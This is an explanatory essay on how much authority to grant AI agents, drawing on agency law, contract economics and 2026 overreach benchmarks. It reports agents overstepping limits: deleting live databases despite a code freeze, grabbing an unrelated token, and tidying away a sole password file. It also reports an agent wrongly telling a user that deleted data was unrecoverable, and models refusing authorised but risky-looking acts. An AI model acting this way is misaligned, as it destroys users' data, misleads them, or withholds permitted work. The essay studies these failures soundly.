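No customer could have prevented a theft on this scale by narrowing its own grant. Each token opened only one customer's account, as attenuation requires, but Salesloft held all the tokens, so the thief could take them together. The keys in the support cases extended the damage. A customer reviewing Drift's permissions would have seen that it had access to support records, but not that some of those records contained keys to other systems.

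## Acting within a grant but beyond its intent

The thief who stole Drift's tokens used valid grants for something no customer wanted. A delegate can also misuse a valid grant without a thief or a planted instruction, by misjudging what the principal wants. The problem lies in the acts that Ana's grant covers but that she would not approve. Most of what she would approve isn't recorded anywhere, so the delegate has to infer it.

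Acts of this kind often look helpful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a study in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's tasks. Some were *action overreach*, such as phoning the airport without being asked, and others were *data overreach*, such as reading bank activity to help with a trip budget. If Ana's assistant had access to her mail, it might read a year of messages to find out which hotels she likes.

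### How agency law reads a grant

Under the American Law Institute's text, a delegate's actual authority rests on a reasonable reading of the principal's wishes and also covers acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. For Ana's errand, giving the hotel her name is necessary, and phoning to say she will arrive late is incidental. Booking a restaurant is neither, even if she would probably enjoy the meal.

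A reasonable reading of a request depends partly on what the delegate knows. If the assistant knows that Ana says "Lyon" when she means the suburb where her company has its office, that meaning applies, and a literal reading is no defence. Otherwise, the assistant should read the request as a reasonable person in its position would, given the circumstances and its duty of loyalty.

Courts traditionally read powers of attorney narrowly. If a document lets a nephew sell his aunt's house "and do anything else I could do", a court may take the general phrase to cover only acts that help to sell the house. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a delegate needs express permission to give away the principal's property or change who receives her life insurance. The principal may no longer be able to notice or correct a mistake by the time the delegate uses the document, and the delegate may gain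 from the gift.

The same reasons apply to some of what a language-model agent does. It often works while its principal is away, and she may be unable to reverse a deletion or a payment. These are reasons to read its authority over such acts narrowly, and its authority to look up a train time more generously. If all its authority were read narrowly, the agent would have to stop and ask whether "book a room" includes paying the city's tourist tax.

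### Who pays for a misreading

Suppose Ana has told the hotel that her assistant handles her travel, and the assistant books the €900 suite. Ana's statement gives the assistant apparent authority, so she must honour the booking. She can then try to recover her loss from the assistant.

If Ana hadn't said or done anything to support the hotel's belief, the booking generally wouldn't bind her unless she later approved it. The hotel could usually claim against the assistant instead, because someone who makes a contract for another person implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so.

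The American Law Institute's text treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. If Ana's program books the suite on the hotel's website, she will therefore probably have to pay for it, much as if she had clicked the wrong button, unless the hotel had reason to know of the mistake. She may have a claim against the program's vendor, but software contracts commonly limit such claims.

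A human assistant who may have to pay for mistakes has a reason to read instructions carefully. A program does not face that prospect, so any restraint has to come from its training, its instructions or the controls around it.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at more than 1,200 records. According to Lemkin's posts, the agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he could. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

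PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a Cursor coding agent running a Claude Opus model hit a credential error while working in a test environment. The agent looked for another credential and found a token created for managing web domains. The database and its backups were on the same storage volume at the company's hosting provider, and the agent used the token to delete that volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and the provider's software didn't require confirmation.

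Both agents had access that allowed the deletions. Lemkin had explicitly ruled out deletion, but his freeze was only text for the model to read. PocketOS had meant its token for domains, but the token also worked for other operations, and the provider's software couldn't check what the token was meant for. Narrower credentials would have stopped both deletions, however the agents interpreted their instructions.

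### Tidying up more than the user asked

Qu and colleagues built OverEager-Bench to measure how often coding agents overreach when given harmless requests. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are obviously rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth, `.env.old`, looks like rubbish but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the first two and ask about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five when running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

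The benchmark has 500 scenarios of 24 kinds. Qu and colleagues gave each scenario "traps", acts outside the intended scope that change something or read sensitive data. They kept a scenario only if a scripted careful agent could finish the task without triggering a trap and a scripted careless one triggered at least one. They then applied fixed rules to command logs and file snapshots to check what the real agents did in about 7,500 runs.

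On a separate set of 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues compared requests that stated the limits with otherwise identical requests that didn't. The table shows how often Claude Code triggered a trap with three different models:

| Model inside Claude Code | Limits stated | Limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

A test that spells out the limits may therefore measure whether an agent can follow a list, not whether it can infer what the user meant. But the size of the effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand. In the full set, where the wording and the files also varied, the gap for GLM-4.6 fell from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. When they ran the 76 scenarios twice without stated limits, MiniMax-M2.7's rate was 6.6% in one run and 21.1%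 in the other.

The differences between products were larger and more stable:

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low overreach rates to its asking before it continues. It also completed the most tasks, so asking doesn't seem to have hindered it much. But the products differ in other ways, including their instructions to the model, and nobody tested the same product with and without asking. OpenHands also had twice as long for each task, and its overreach rates exclude runs that timed out. The tests disabled the products' permission gates, so the figures don't apply to users who review each action.

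The rules also overcount. Two people reviewed 50 runs, of which the rules had flagged 25, and the reviewers' labels supported only 19 of those flags. All six false alarms came from one kind of scenario, which accounted for about 18% of Claude Code's violations in a repeat of the benchmark. A higher rate also doesn't always mean more serious harm. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 had more than twice GLM-4.6's rate but triggered only 14 critical traps, compared with 39 for GLM-4.6.

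### Choosing a broader tool than the task needs

An agent can also overreach by choosing a broader tool than it needs, even if nothing goes wrong afterwards. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six can complete the task. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, because choosing a broad tool would be reasonable if the narrow ones couldn't do the job.

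When the agent calls a narrow tool, the simulation may return a harmless error, such as a failed connection. The agent then has up to five turns to try again, switch tools or stop. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a broad tool before trying every narrow one available.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made this much more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Most models were more likely to take administrator rights or skip a safety check than to extend an action to more users or systems.

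An agent that gives up after an error also gets a low rate of over-privileged choices. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), which also used 544 scenarios in eight domains, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an over-privileged choice in 1.5% of them but completed 19.9%. A low rate is better evidence of restraint if the agent also finishes its work.

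*FORTIS* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tests how ten models choose among Agent Skills. It covers email, online shopping and files, with 20 skills in each area spread across five levels of privilege. In email, for example, one skill shows only folder names and message counts, while another can view everything and reorganise messages in bulk. The model sees a request and a short description of every skill, and has to name one. The prompt doesn't show privilege levels or ask for the narrowest skill.

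The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of 600 requests. They failed on 3.3% to 16.7% of requests that made the necessary authority fairly explicit, and on 75.3% to 87.3% of those whose wording suggested a broader scope than the task needed.

Failures include empty or unreadable answers as well as over-privileged choices. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest failure rate, at 51.2%, but it chose an over-privileged skill in only about 30.5% of requests, the lowest share of any model. For most of the others, every failure was an over-privileged choice. This doesn't make GPT-5.5 the most restrained model, because its empty answers left fewer chances to choose an over-privileged skill. Among the requests it answered, it chose one about 38% of the time, slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.7's 35.5%.

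In a second test, Li and colleagues gave the model the right skill, including a document that stated its limits, and asked which tools it would use. Failure rates ranged from 45.2% to 66.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice, so software outside the model should enforce them.

### Why the rates differ so much

Claude Sonnet 4.6 took part in all three benchmarks, with very different results:

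| Benchmark | Rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | What counts as overreach |
|---|---|---|
| OverEager-Bench | 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the product | changing something outside the intended scope, or reading sensitive data there |
| ToolPrivBench | about 2.6% | using a broad tool before trying every narrow one |
| FORTIS, choosing a skill | 40.3% | naming a skill with more privilege than the labelled one |

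These figures measure different things. OverEager-Bench requires an agent to act, while FORTIS only requires a model to name a skill. Li and colleagues also wrote many of their requests to make the broader option attractive, so their rates would describe everyday use only if everyday requests had the same mixture of wordings. Similarly, ToolPrivBench's rates depend on how often its simulated tools fail.

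All three benchmarks compare the model's behaviour with limits or a minimum that someone has labelled in advance. This is fair for `.env.old`, since few users would want an agent to destroy the only copy of their passwords. It is less fair when the request is ambiguous. Suppose Ana asks for "a complete picture of my inbox". A label might allow only the number of messages in each folder, but a reasonable assistant could think she wants to know what the messages are about. Under agency law, the interpretation would depend on what Ana's words and circumstances suggested, and a broader reading might be correct.

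The second FORTIS test is stricter still, counting an answer as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the labelled set, even one with no more privilege than the others. No model matched the labelled set in more than 2.2% of online shopping requests. Li and colleagues conclude that the boundary is hard to work out from the documentation. But several sets of tools may also have been reasonable, since some tasks have no unique minimum. Two members of the team checked 200 labels from both tests and agreed on 193, but people who know how a benchmark works may agree on a label that its users would dispute.

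*OverAct* (2026), a benchmark of 720 episodes, avoids some of this confusion by separating three scopes: the tools that the user's literal words require, what a particular user would want, and what an organisation's policy permits. It uses the first for scoring. If a customer asks a banking agent to check a balance, looking at recent payments exceeds the literal request, but some customers would welcome it and the bank might allow it. The paper doesn't claim that every excess under its scoring would displease the user or cause harm.

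*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a different distinction, between acts that the request doesn't authorise and acts that it doesn't need. It treats an act as unnecessary if the task still succeeds without it. One example is a published skill for tracking work sessions. When a user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill also instructs the agent to collect details of the computer and send the report to an outside Telegram account. Sending such a report would be proper if the user had asked for it. The paper's program confirmed excess acts in 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or about 10%.

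Removing one act at a time can count too many acts as unnecessary. If Ana's assistant checks the hotel's price on two websites, the task would still succeed if either check were removed, so both count as unnecessary, even though the assistant needed one of them. Agency law is more permissive, since a second check is plausibly incidental to finding a room for at most €600.

### Newer models

Models released since these tests still overreach. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on a benchmark that *DelegationBench* (2026) calls AuthorizationBench. *DelegationBench* reports that the benchmark has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases, and that agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, depending on the model and the software around it.

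In 87 pairs of matched scenarios, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% of runs with maliciously injected instructions. Controls against injected instructions would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

Agents that consulted the user overreached in 13.9% of runs, compared with 21.7% for those that didn't. This difference doesn't prove that asking caused the restraint, because an agent may ask more often on tasks where the limits are easier to notice. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked before completing its task in 8.3% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 45.6%. *DelegationBench* reports that models ask less often when acting than their own judgements about the same kind of situation would suggest.

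Refusing authorised acts is also an error. *DelegationBench* cites work by Yang and colleagues on the AgentBoundary benchmark, in which models blocked unauthorised acts well but often refused authorised ones that looked risky. Models would score well for those refusals on a benchmark that counts only overreach.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that this was partly because the model tended in internal tests to go beyond the authorised scope of its tasks without checking back.

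### Training models to hold back

General safety training doesn't reliably teach a model to choose narrow tools. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut the harmfulness score of a small Qwen2.5 model from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For a small Mistral model, over-privileged use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. This makes sense because a request to read a calendar is harmless, and learning to refuse harmful requests gives the model no practice in choosing the narrower of two tools that can both read the calendar.

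Simpler measures change what the model reads. Yang and colleagues instructed models to prefer narrow tools and to retry before escalating, but the instruction helped less once tools began to fail. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* tested the effect of showing eight models each tool's privilege level. Their average rate of over-privileged choices fell by 9 to 13 percentage points in every domain, from starting rates between 24% and 32%.

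Yang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen3 models directly to choose between narrow and broad tools. The models first learned from written examples that compared the tools' permissions and distinguished temporary errors from real limitations. They then practised in simulated scenarios, receiving the highest reward for finishing with a narrow tool and the largest penalty for using a broad tool without trying a narrow one.

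Over-privileged use fell from 64.9% to 27.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model. It fell to 39.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 18.9%, still almost one scenario in five, for a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. Scores on general tests changed little, with the largest drop about three points. However, the training and test scenarios, though separate, followed the same design.

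Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, score what an agent does across a whole task, including tasks that really need broad access. They rate each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions:

- changing data
- running code
- reaching outside the environment
- reading secrets
- affecting many things at once
- leaving lasting changes

A program rates the action before it runs and again from its observed effects, and keeps the higher value for each dimension. It therefore counts an attempt even if the environment blocks it. If z is the highest value the agent reaches on a dimension and z_req is the value that the task's label allows, the excess on that dimension is

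max(z − z_req, 0).

Suppose a user asks the agent only to read a bug report and suggest a fix. The allowed value for changing data is 0, so if the agent edits the code and the edit scores 0.6, the excess is 0.6. Caution on another dimension can't offset this, because the excess on any dimension can't be negative.

Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 1,500 tasks, rewarding it for completing the task and penalizing it for using excess authority. They then tested it on 500 other tasks. "Safe success", which means completing the task with the required evidence and no excess authority, rose from 64.36% to 98.48% of runs. Runs that succeeded with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Although large in relative terms, this drop accounts for less than four of the 34 points gained in safe success. Most of the gain came from completing tasks that the original model had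 failed.

The headline result also comes from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of test tasks, that run reached 97.63% safe success, while the other two reached about 86%.

The training carried over poorly to ToolPrivBench. With the standard prompt, the rate of over-privileged use was 45.2% for the original model and 45.0% for the trained one. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench's scenario types, and the rate fell to 38.1%. An explicit instruction to prefer narrow tools reduced it further, to 26.7%. The model seems to have learned restraint in particular kinds of situation, so it may still overreach when a new tool fails in an unfamiliar way. Tu and Tu recommend using such training in addition to permission gates and sandboxes, because it makes overreach less frequent but can't guarantee that a particular deletion won't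 happen.

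## Why the minimal scope cannot be fixed in advance

A narrow grant can stop a deletion whether or not the model has learned restraint, but someone has to write the grant before the work starts. Ana can do this fairly well for the room in Lyon. But suppose a trade fair has filled every hotel near her meeting, and the only rooms left are ones the organisers hold for exhibitors. The assistant would have to log in to the company's exhibitor account to book one, and nobody would have thought to include that login in a grant to book a hotel room.

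Ana states a goal and leaves the steps to the assistant. Those steps depend on what the assistant finds along the way and, as the two booking plans showed, on which plan it picks. Ana writes a fixed grant before the assistant has found anything, so the grant will sometimes leave out a permission the task needs or include one it doesn't.

Zhou and Zhang list setting the minimal scope in advance among the basic difficulties of controlling agents. The first grant has to leave room for useful discovery and still limit what the agent does with the results. They compare this difficulty to a problem Harel and Marron described in software design, where people often can't say what they want a system to do until they have seen it work in its environment. Agents are also commercially valuable because they work flexibly, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that this tempts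 developers to hand over a broad set of tools and credentials at the start.

The conclusion says only that a fixed grant will "sometimes" be wrong. How often depends on the kind of work.

### Routine work, looking first and working in stages

A principal who states only a goal may still know the steps. If the assistant pays the same supplier every month, last month's steps will probably work again. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives some support for this. It compared a language model's labels with human labels for the permissions that 60 office requests would need. The two sets disagreed on 20 of 688 decisions, with a kappa score of 0.917, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A review attributed ten of the disagreements to human error and couldn't settle two. The corrections were mostly to high-risk permissions, where mistakes matter most.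 Both sets of labels came from reading the requests, so their agreement doesn't prove that an agent could finish the work with those permissions.

Someone who knows the steps of a task may still not know which permissions those steps require. *Least Privilege Calls to Amazon Web Services* examines which permissions a program needs to make a single call to Amazon's cloud, and finds Amazon's documentation inadequate for working this out. Some of the published example policies grant too much. The researchers identified the permissions for almost all of 707 methods in five services. This kind of missing information can be worked out once and used by others until Amazon changes the service. Ana, however, could not have found out about the exhibitor rooms on Monday if the organisers only released them on Tuesday.

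Another reply is that the assistant can look before it acts. Ana could give it read-only access, wait for its report, and then write the grant for the booking. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) covers requests where this would help because an important detail is in a file or on a web page that nobody has read yet. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill saved in a file, the user can't name the payee or the amount in a grant without opening the file first. The paper's benchmark includes requests like this both in their original form and with the details filled in. A good system should ask the user about the payment in the first case and allow it in the second.

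Looking first to decide what access to grant creates its own problems. To find one customer number, the assistant might need to search a whole mailbox, and it then holds private data for the rest of the session. The bill may also be forged, and a grant based on it would then authorise a payment to the forger. And some facts can be learned only by acting. A programmer often can't tell whether a fix works without running the program, which may write files or contact other systems.

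Ana could also divide the task into stages and write a grant for each. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes PORTICO, a program that does something similar for coding agents. In its example, an agent has to carry a timeout change from `src/api.py` into `src/serialization.py`. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the command that runs the test. A contract written for the task lists the second file as available on demand. The agent can request that file when it reaches that part of the work, and PORTICO revokes access once that part is finished. If the agent requests `notes/packaging.md`, which sounds relevant but isn't in the contract, PORTICO denies the request.

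Granting permissions in stages shortens the time the agent holds each one, but whoever wrote the contract still had to anticipate that the agent might need the second file. If the timeout also turned out to matter in a third file, the agent would be stuck. Someone could instead write each stage's grant after seeing the results of the previous stage. That would work much better, but the grants would no longer be fixed in advance, so it is not an objection to the argument.

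A refusal doesn't always mean that the grant was too narrow. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict security policies, first replays each task's reference solution under the strictest policy. If the policy blocks that solution, the researchers try to write one that complies. They count a task as "blocked by design" only when the policy forbids something the task itself requires. Similarly, the assistant that can't use the exhibitor account might still find a room half an hour away by train, if Ana would accept one.

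So the argument is weak for the monthly payment but strong for debugging, research and other work meant to find something out. It is also stronger when one grant must serve many tasks, a problem that *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* raises for general-purpose agents.

### Twenty permissions that a task might need

A simple calculation gives a sense of the trade-off. Suppose that a task has a core of permissions it certainly needs, and 20 others that it might need, each with a probability of 0.05 and independently of the rest. If Ana grants k of the 20, then

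chance of finishing without an interruption = 0.95^(20 − k)

average number of granted permissions left unused = 0.95k

| Extra permissions granted | Tasks that finish uninterrupted | Unused permissions, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 |
| 10 | 60% | 9.5 |
| 15 | 77% | 14.25 |
| 18 | 90% | 17.1 |
| 20 | 100% | 19 |

The average task needs only one of the 20 extra permissions, yet if Ana grants none of them, nearly two tasks in three stop partway. For nine tasks in ten to finish, she has to grant 18, about 17 of which will go unused. She has no reason to prefer one permission to another, so no number in between works well.

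If she does have a reason, she can choose a much better scope. Suppose two of the permissions are each needed with probability 0.4 and the other 18 with probability about 0.011 each, so that the average task still needs one. Granting only the two likely ones lets 82% of tasks finish and leaves an average of 1.2 permissions unused.

The assumption of independence matters even more. If the probability of needing each permission is still 0.05, but one task in 20 needs all 20 permissions and the rest need none, 95% of tasks finish without extra permissions. If every task instead needs exactly one of the 20, each equally likely, no task finishes without an extra permission. The probability for each permission is the same in these two cases as in the independent one, so a company that knows only how often its agents use each permission can't work out how often a narrow grant would interrupt them.

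### Contracts that leave things open

Employers had this problem long before anyone had agents to authorise. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), Herbert Simon asked why people sign employment contracts instead of buying each piece of work separately. In his model, a sales contract fixes a particular act, x, when the parties sign, while an employment contract fixes only a wage and a set of acts, X, from which the employer later chooses. Simon called X the worker's "area of acceptance".

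Suppose a shop owner will need help tomorrow at the till or in the stockroom, with each equally likely. The right job is worth €100 to her and the wrong one €40. She can expect €70 if she chooses today and €100 if she waits until tomorrow, so waiting is worth €30 to her. She can share some of that with a worker who doesn't much mind which job it is. But if the worker hates the stockroom and would want another €50 to risk being sent there, the two of them do better to agree on the till today.

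A grant reverses the roles. The assistant chooses the act and Ana lives with the result, so she is in the position of Simon's worker. She can let the assistant pick among three similar hotels because she hardly cares which one it picks. She has good reason to keep "delete old mail" out of the set, even if deleting mail might conceivably help. In Simon's model, nobody has to predict which act will be best, but someone still has to draw the boundary of X. A further problem is how wide to draw it when the delegate knows more than the principal.

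Later economists, including Oliver Williamson and Oliver Hart, call a contract "incomplete" if it doesn't say what should happen in every circumstance that matters. The parties may fail to foresee a circumstance, find it too expensive to negotiate over, or leave it out because no court could establish whether it had occurred. Such gaps don't imply carelessness, since even for a hotel booking, a contract that covered trade fairs, floods and rail strikes would cost more than the room.

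Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied the idea to reward functions, the formulas used to score an AI system's behavior in training, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). In their example, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path because the designers never mentioned vases. A human worker paid by the box would walk around it. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but law, custom and ordinary decency supply the missing terms, and the worker knows roughly what they are. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers can't expect to write a complete reward function, and that AI systems will need some way to fill gaps as people do.

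A grant limits what an agent can do rather than setting its goals, so gaps in a grant have different consequences from gaps in a reward function. If a list of permissions omits the exhibitor account, the software enforcing it will refuse access even when any sensible person would allow it, because the software can't take custom or decency into account. When the list is too generous, the agent has to use its own judgement to supply the missing limits, and benchmarks of overreach show mixed results.

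### Why no algorithm can settle it

No algorithm can always work out from an assistant's code which permissions the assistant will use. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P and then reads Ana's mail. The new program will use the permission to read mail if and only if P finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program will use the permission could therefore always tell whether a program finishes, which is impossible for the same reason as in Harrison and colleagues' proof about the leaking of rights.

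That covers whether a program *uses* a permission. It is harder to determine whether the program *needs* it, because a program may read the mail and then never use what it found.

The result matters less in practice than it seems to, because algorithms can settle the question for many particular programs. A cautious analysis can also list every permission a program might use, but the list may include many that the program never uses, so relying on it leads back to an over-broad grant. Language-model agents face a plainer obstacle. An agent's next call depends on web pages and messages that it hasn't read yet, and even a perfect analysis of the software wouldn't supply these, since some of them don't exist yet.

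People can test whether a task needs a permission if they can repeat the task. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for the rules that software projects write for coding agents, some of which ask for extra permissions. It runs a coding task in a sandbox with the permission and again without it. If the second run also meets the task's acceptance conditions, the permission wasn't necessary, and Aletheia reports the rule as suspicious. The result applies only to that task and those conditions. The method also requires a copy of the project that an agent can safely work on twice. Ana can't use it to test whether her assistant needs her calendar, because the assistant can book the last room in Lyon only once.

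### Asking models to predict the permissions

Since no general algorithm exists, developers might ask a language model for its best estimate. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests how good such estimates are. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic tasks for a command-line agent. The model receives the instruction and the environment, and before any work begins it must write a policy stating which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Programs check whether the task succeeds under the model's policy and whether an attack does.

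Leading models often left out permissions the work required, and also granted ones that it never used or that exposed sensitive files. Both errors occurred together, so making a model more cautious or more generous wouldn't correct them. Zabolotnii takes this as evidence that authority doesn't vary along a single scale from less to more.

More reasoning didn't help either. It made each model more consistent in how it failed. Some produced broad policies that left sensitive files exposed, and others produced tight policies that caused the task to fail.

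Yan and colleagues blame the use of a single pass, in which the model has to find every necessary file and reject every unnecessary one at the same time. They use two stages instead. The model first simulates the task step by step and grants whatever the steps seem to require, then checks whether the task justifies each grant and how sensitive it is. For models that had tended to grant too little, this raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8%, and attacks succeeded less often for every model tested.

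If a model finds permissions it had missed by imagining the steps of a task, it could have predicted them from the start. AuthBench is thus good evidence that models are bad at writing fixed grants, but weaker evidence that nobody could write good ones. Some of the errors may also depend on the route an agent takes through the task. As Xu notes, AuthBench treats the policy with the fewest entries as the correct one, while its developers acknowledge that two agents might solve a task in different ways and so need different files.

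### Policies mined from logs

Companies with years of records can also base predictions on what people and programs did before. Cloud services log each request, and a program can turn these logs into a policy. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024) apply this approach to Amazon's cloud in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*. Customers don't usually know exactly which permissions an application needs, so the method starts with the policy they have written and tightens it to fit the recorded use.

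Matthew Sanders and Chuan Yue have studied how well the past predicts the future here. Sanders and Yue (2018), in *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, start from the position that such policies are always imperfect. A company has to weigh the security risk of granting too much against the effort of correcting grants that are too small. The slides for a later talk, *ACSAC19 Slides* (2024), separate an *observation period*, whose logs the program learns from, and an *operation period*, in which the policy applies. If G is the set of permissions the policy grants and U the set that people try to use in the operation period, the errors are

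over-privilege = the permissions in G but not in U

under-privilege = the permissions in U but not in G

A longer observation period can capture more of the permissions an account will need, but it can also capture more that the account no longer uses. Suppose that an account will use 11 permissions next month. A policy based on the last 30 days of activity grants 12, including 10 of the 11, so it has two permissions too many and one too few. A policy based on the whole past year grants 30, including all 11, but the other 19 will go unused, some of them left over from a project that ended in spring.

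Rules based on attributes can do better than lists. From a record of one engineer restarting one test server, the program might derive the rule that engineers may restart test servers. That rule covers new test servers that appear in no log, but it also covers restarts that nobody will ever need. Sanders and Yue used this approach on 4.7 million events from Amazon's cloud and tested the resulting rules on events that the program hadn't learned from. They report that it kept both kinds of error low. However, a log contains only some of the enormous number of possible attribute combinations. *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020) criticises several earlier methods because they can't produce a good policy from a log that is incomplete or that records access people should never have had.

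Even a complete log would not fully show which permissions are needed. People change jobs and habits, as the slides point out, and rare needs such as restoring a backup may not appear in the log. The log also depends on the old policy, since nobody can successfully use a permission they lack. And, as with the agents' records in *From Procedures to Permissions*, a logged use of a permission doesn't show that the permission was needed.

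These problems are probably worse for a general-purpose agent than for the accounts Sanders and Yue studied. A program that makes a nightly backup does much the same thing each time, but Ana's assistant may book a hotel today and dispute a phone bill tomorrow. A log of a hundred hotel bookings would not show what permissions the assistant needs to dispute the bill.

### What the law allows in an emergency

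Agency law has a rule for events that nobody provided for. The American Law Institute's earlier summary of the subject, published in 1958, gives a delegate extra authority in an emergency, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The conditions are strict:

- Something unforeseen has happened since the principal gave the authority, and its terms don't cover the situation.
- The delegate can't communicate with the principal.
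- The delegate reasonably believes that the act is necessary to prevent a substantial loss to the interests in their care.

English courts have a similar doctrine, agency of necessity, and also ask whether the delegate acted in good faith for the principal's benefit. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), the railway stabled a horse that nobody had collected from the station, and the court made the owner pay the bill. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), bad weather and a strike delayed a cargo of tomatoes on the way to London. The railway sold them locally before they spoiled, but it had to pay the owner damages because it hadn't tried to contact him when it could have.

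Suppose the hotel in Lyon floods while Ana is in the air, and the only other room costs €680. A human assistant with her card might be entitled to book it, although a court could doubt that one night without a room is a substantial loss. If Ana has internet access on the plane, the assistant has to ask her first. And if the card has a €600 limit, the payment won't go through even if the assistant has the legal authority to make it.

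Giving software the same emergency authority would be risky. A court examines the emergency afterwards, with evidence from both sides, and a delegate who invented it may have to pay. A program that checks payments has to decide at once, usually based on what the agent reports. If reporting a flood were enough to raise the limit, an attacker could raise it by writing about a flood on a web page that the agent reads. The second condition would also rarely hold, since an agent can message its principal within seconds, though she may be asleep when the message arrives.

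## How wide to set a grant when the delegate knows more

Ana has to set her limit before anyone knows the room prices or about the trade fair, but the assistant will know both when it books. This is a reason to let it choose, but if it tends to choose grander hotels than she would pay for, she also has a reason to restrict the choice. Economists call the search for the best compromise the *delegation problem*. Bengt Holmström posed it in 1977 and developed it in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984).

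The principal chooses a set D of permitted actions. The delegate then observes the circumstances, θ, and picks the action in D that it likes best. The principal can predict how it will pick, so she chooses the D that gives her the best result on average. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes this as a problem without payments, in which she controls the delegate only by restricting D. A grant to a program is similar, since Ana can limit what the program does but can't usefully offer it a bonus.

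### The best cap in a simple case

Suppose the right price for Ana's hotel room is equally likely to be anything from €250 to €750. The right price is what she would pay if she knew what the assistant knows. The assistant always prefers to spend €150 more than that, perhaps because guests rarely complain that a hotel is too good.

The algebra is easier on a scale where €250 is 0 and €750 is 1. The right price θ is then uniform on [0, 1]. If the assistant pays a, Ana's loss is (a − θ)², so large errors count for much more than small ones. The assistant prefers to pay a = θ + b, where b is its bias, here 0.3.

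If Ana fixes the price herself, without knowing what the assistant knows, her best choice is the midpoint, 1/2, with an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If she sets no limit, the assistant overspends by b every time, and her loss is slightly higher, at b² = 0.090.

With a cap c, the assistant pays θ + b if that is below c, and c otherwise. The cap starts to bind at θ = c − b, so Ana's expected loss is

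L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1

= b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3

The first term covers the cases in which the assistant gets its favourite price, and the second covers those in which the cap stops it. The derivative is

L′(c) = b² − (1 − c)²

This is negative for caps below 1 − b and positive from there up to 1 + b, where the cap no longer binds at all. The best cap is therefore **c = 1 − b**. The formula requires c to be at least b, which holds when b is no more than one half. Substituting the best cap gives

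L(1 − b) = b² − (4/3)b³

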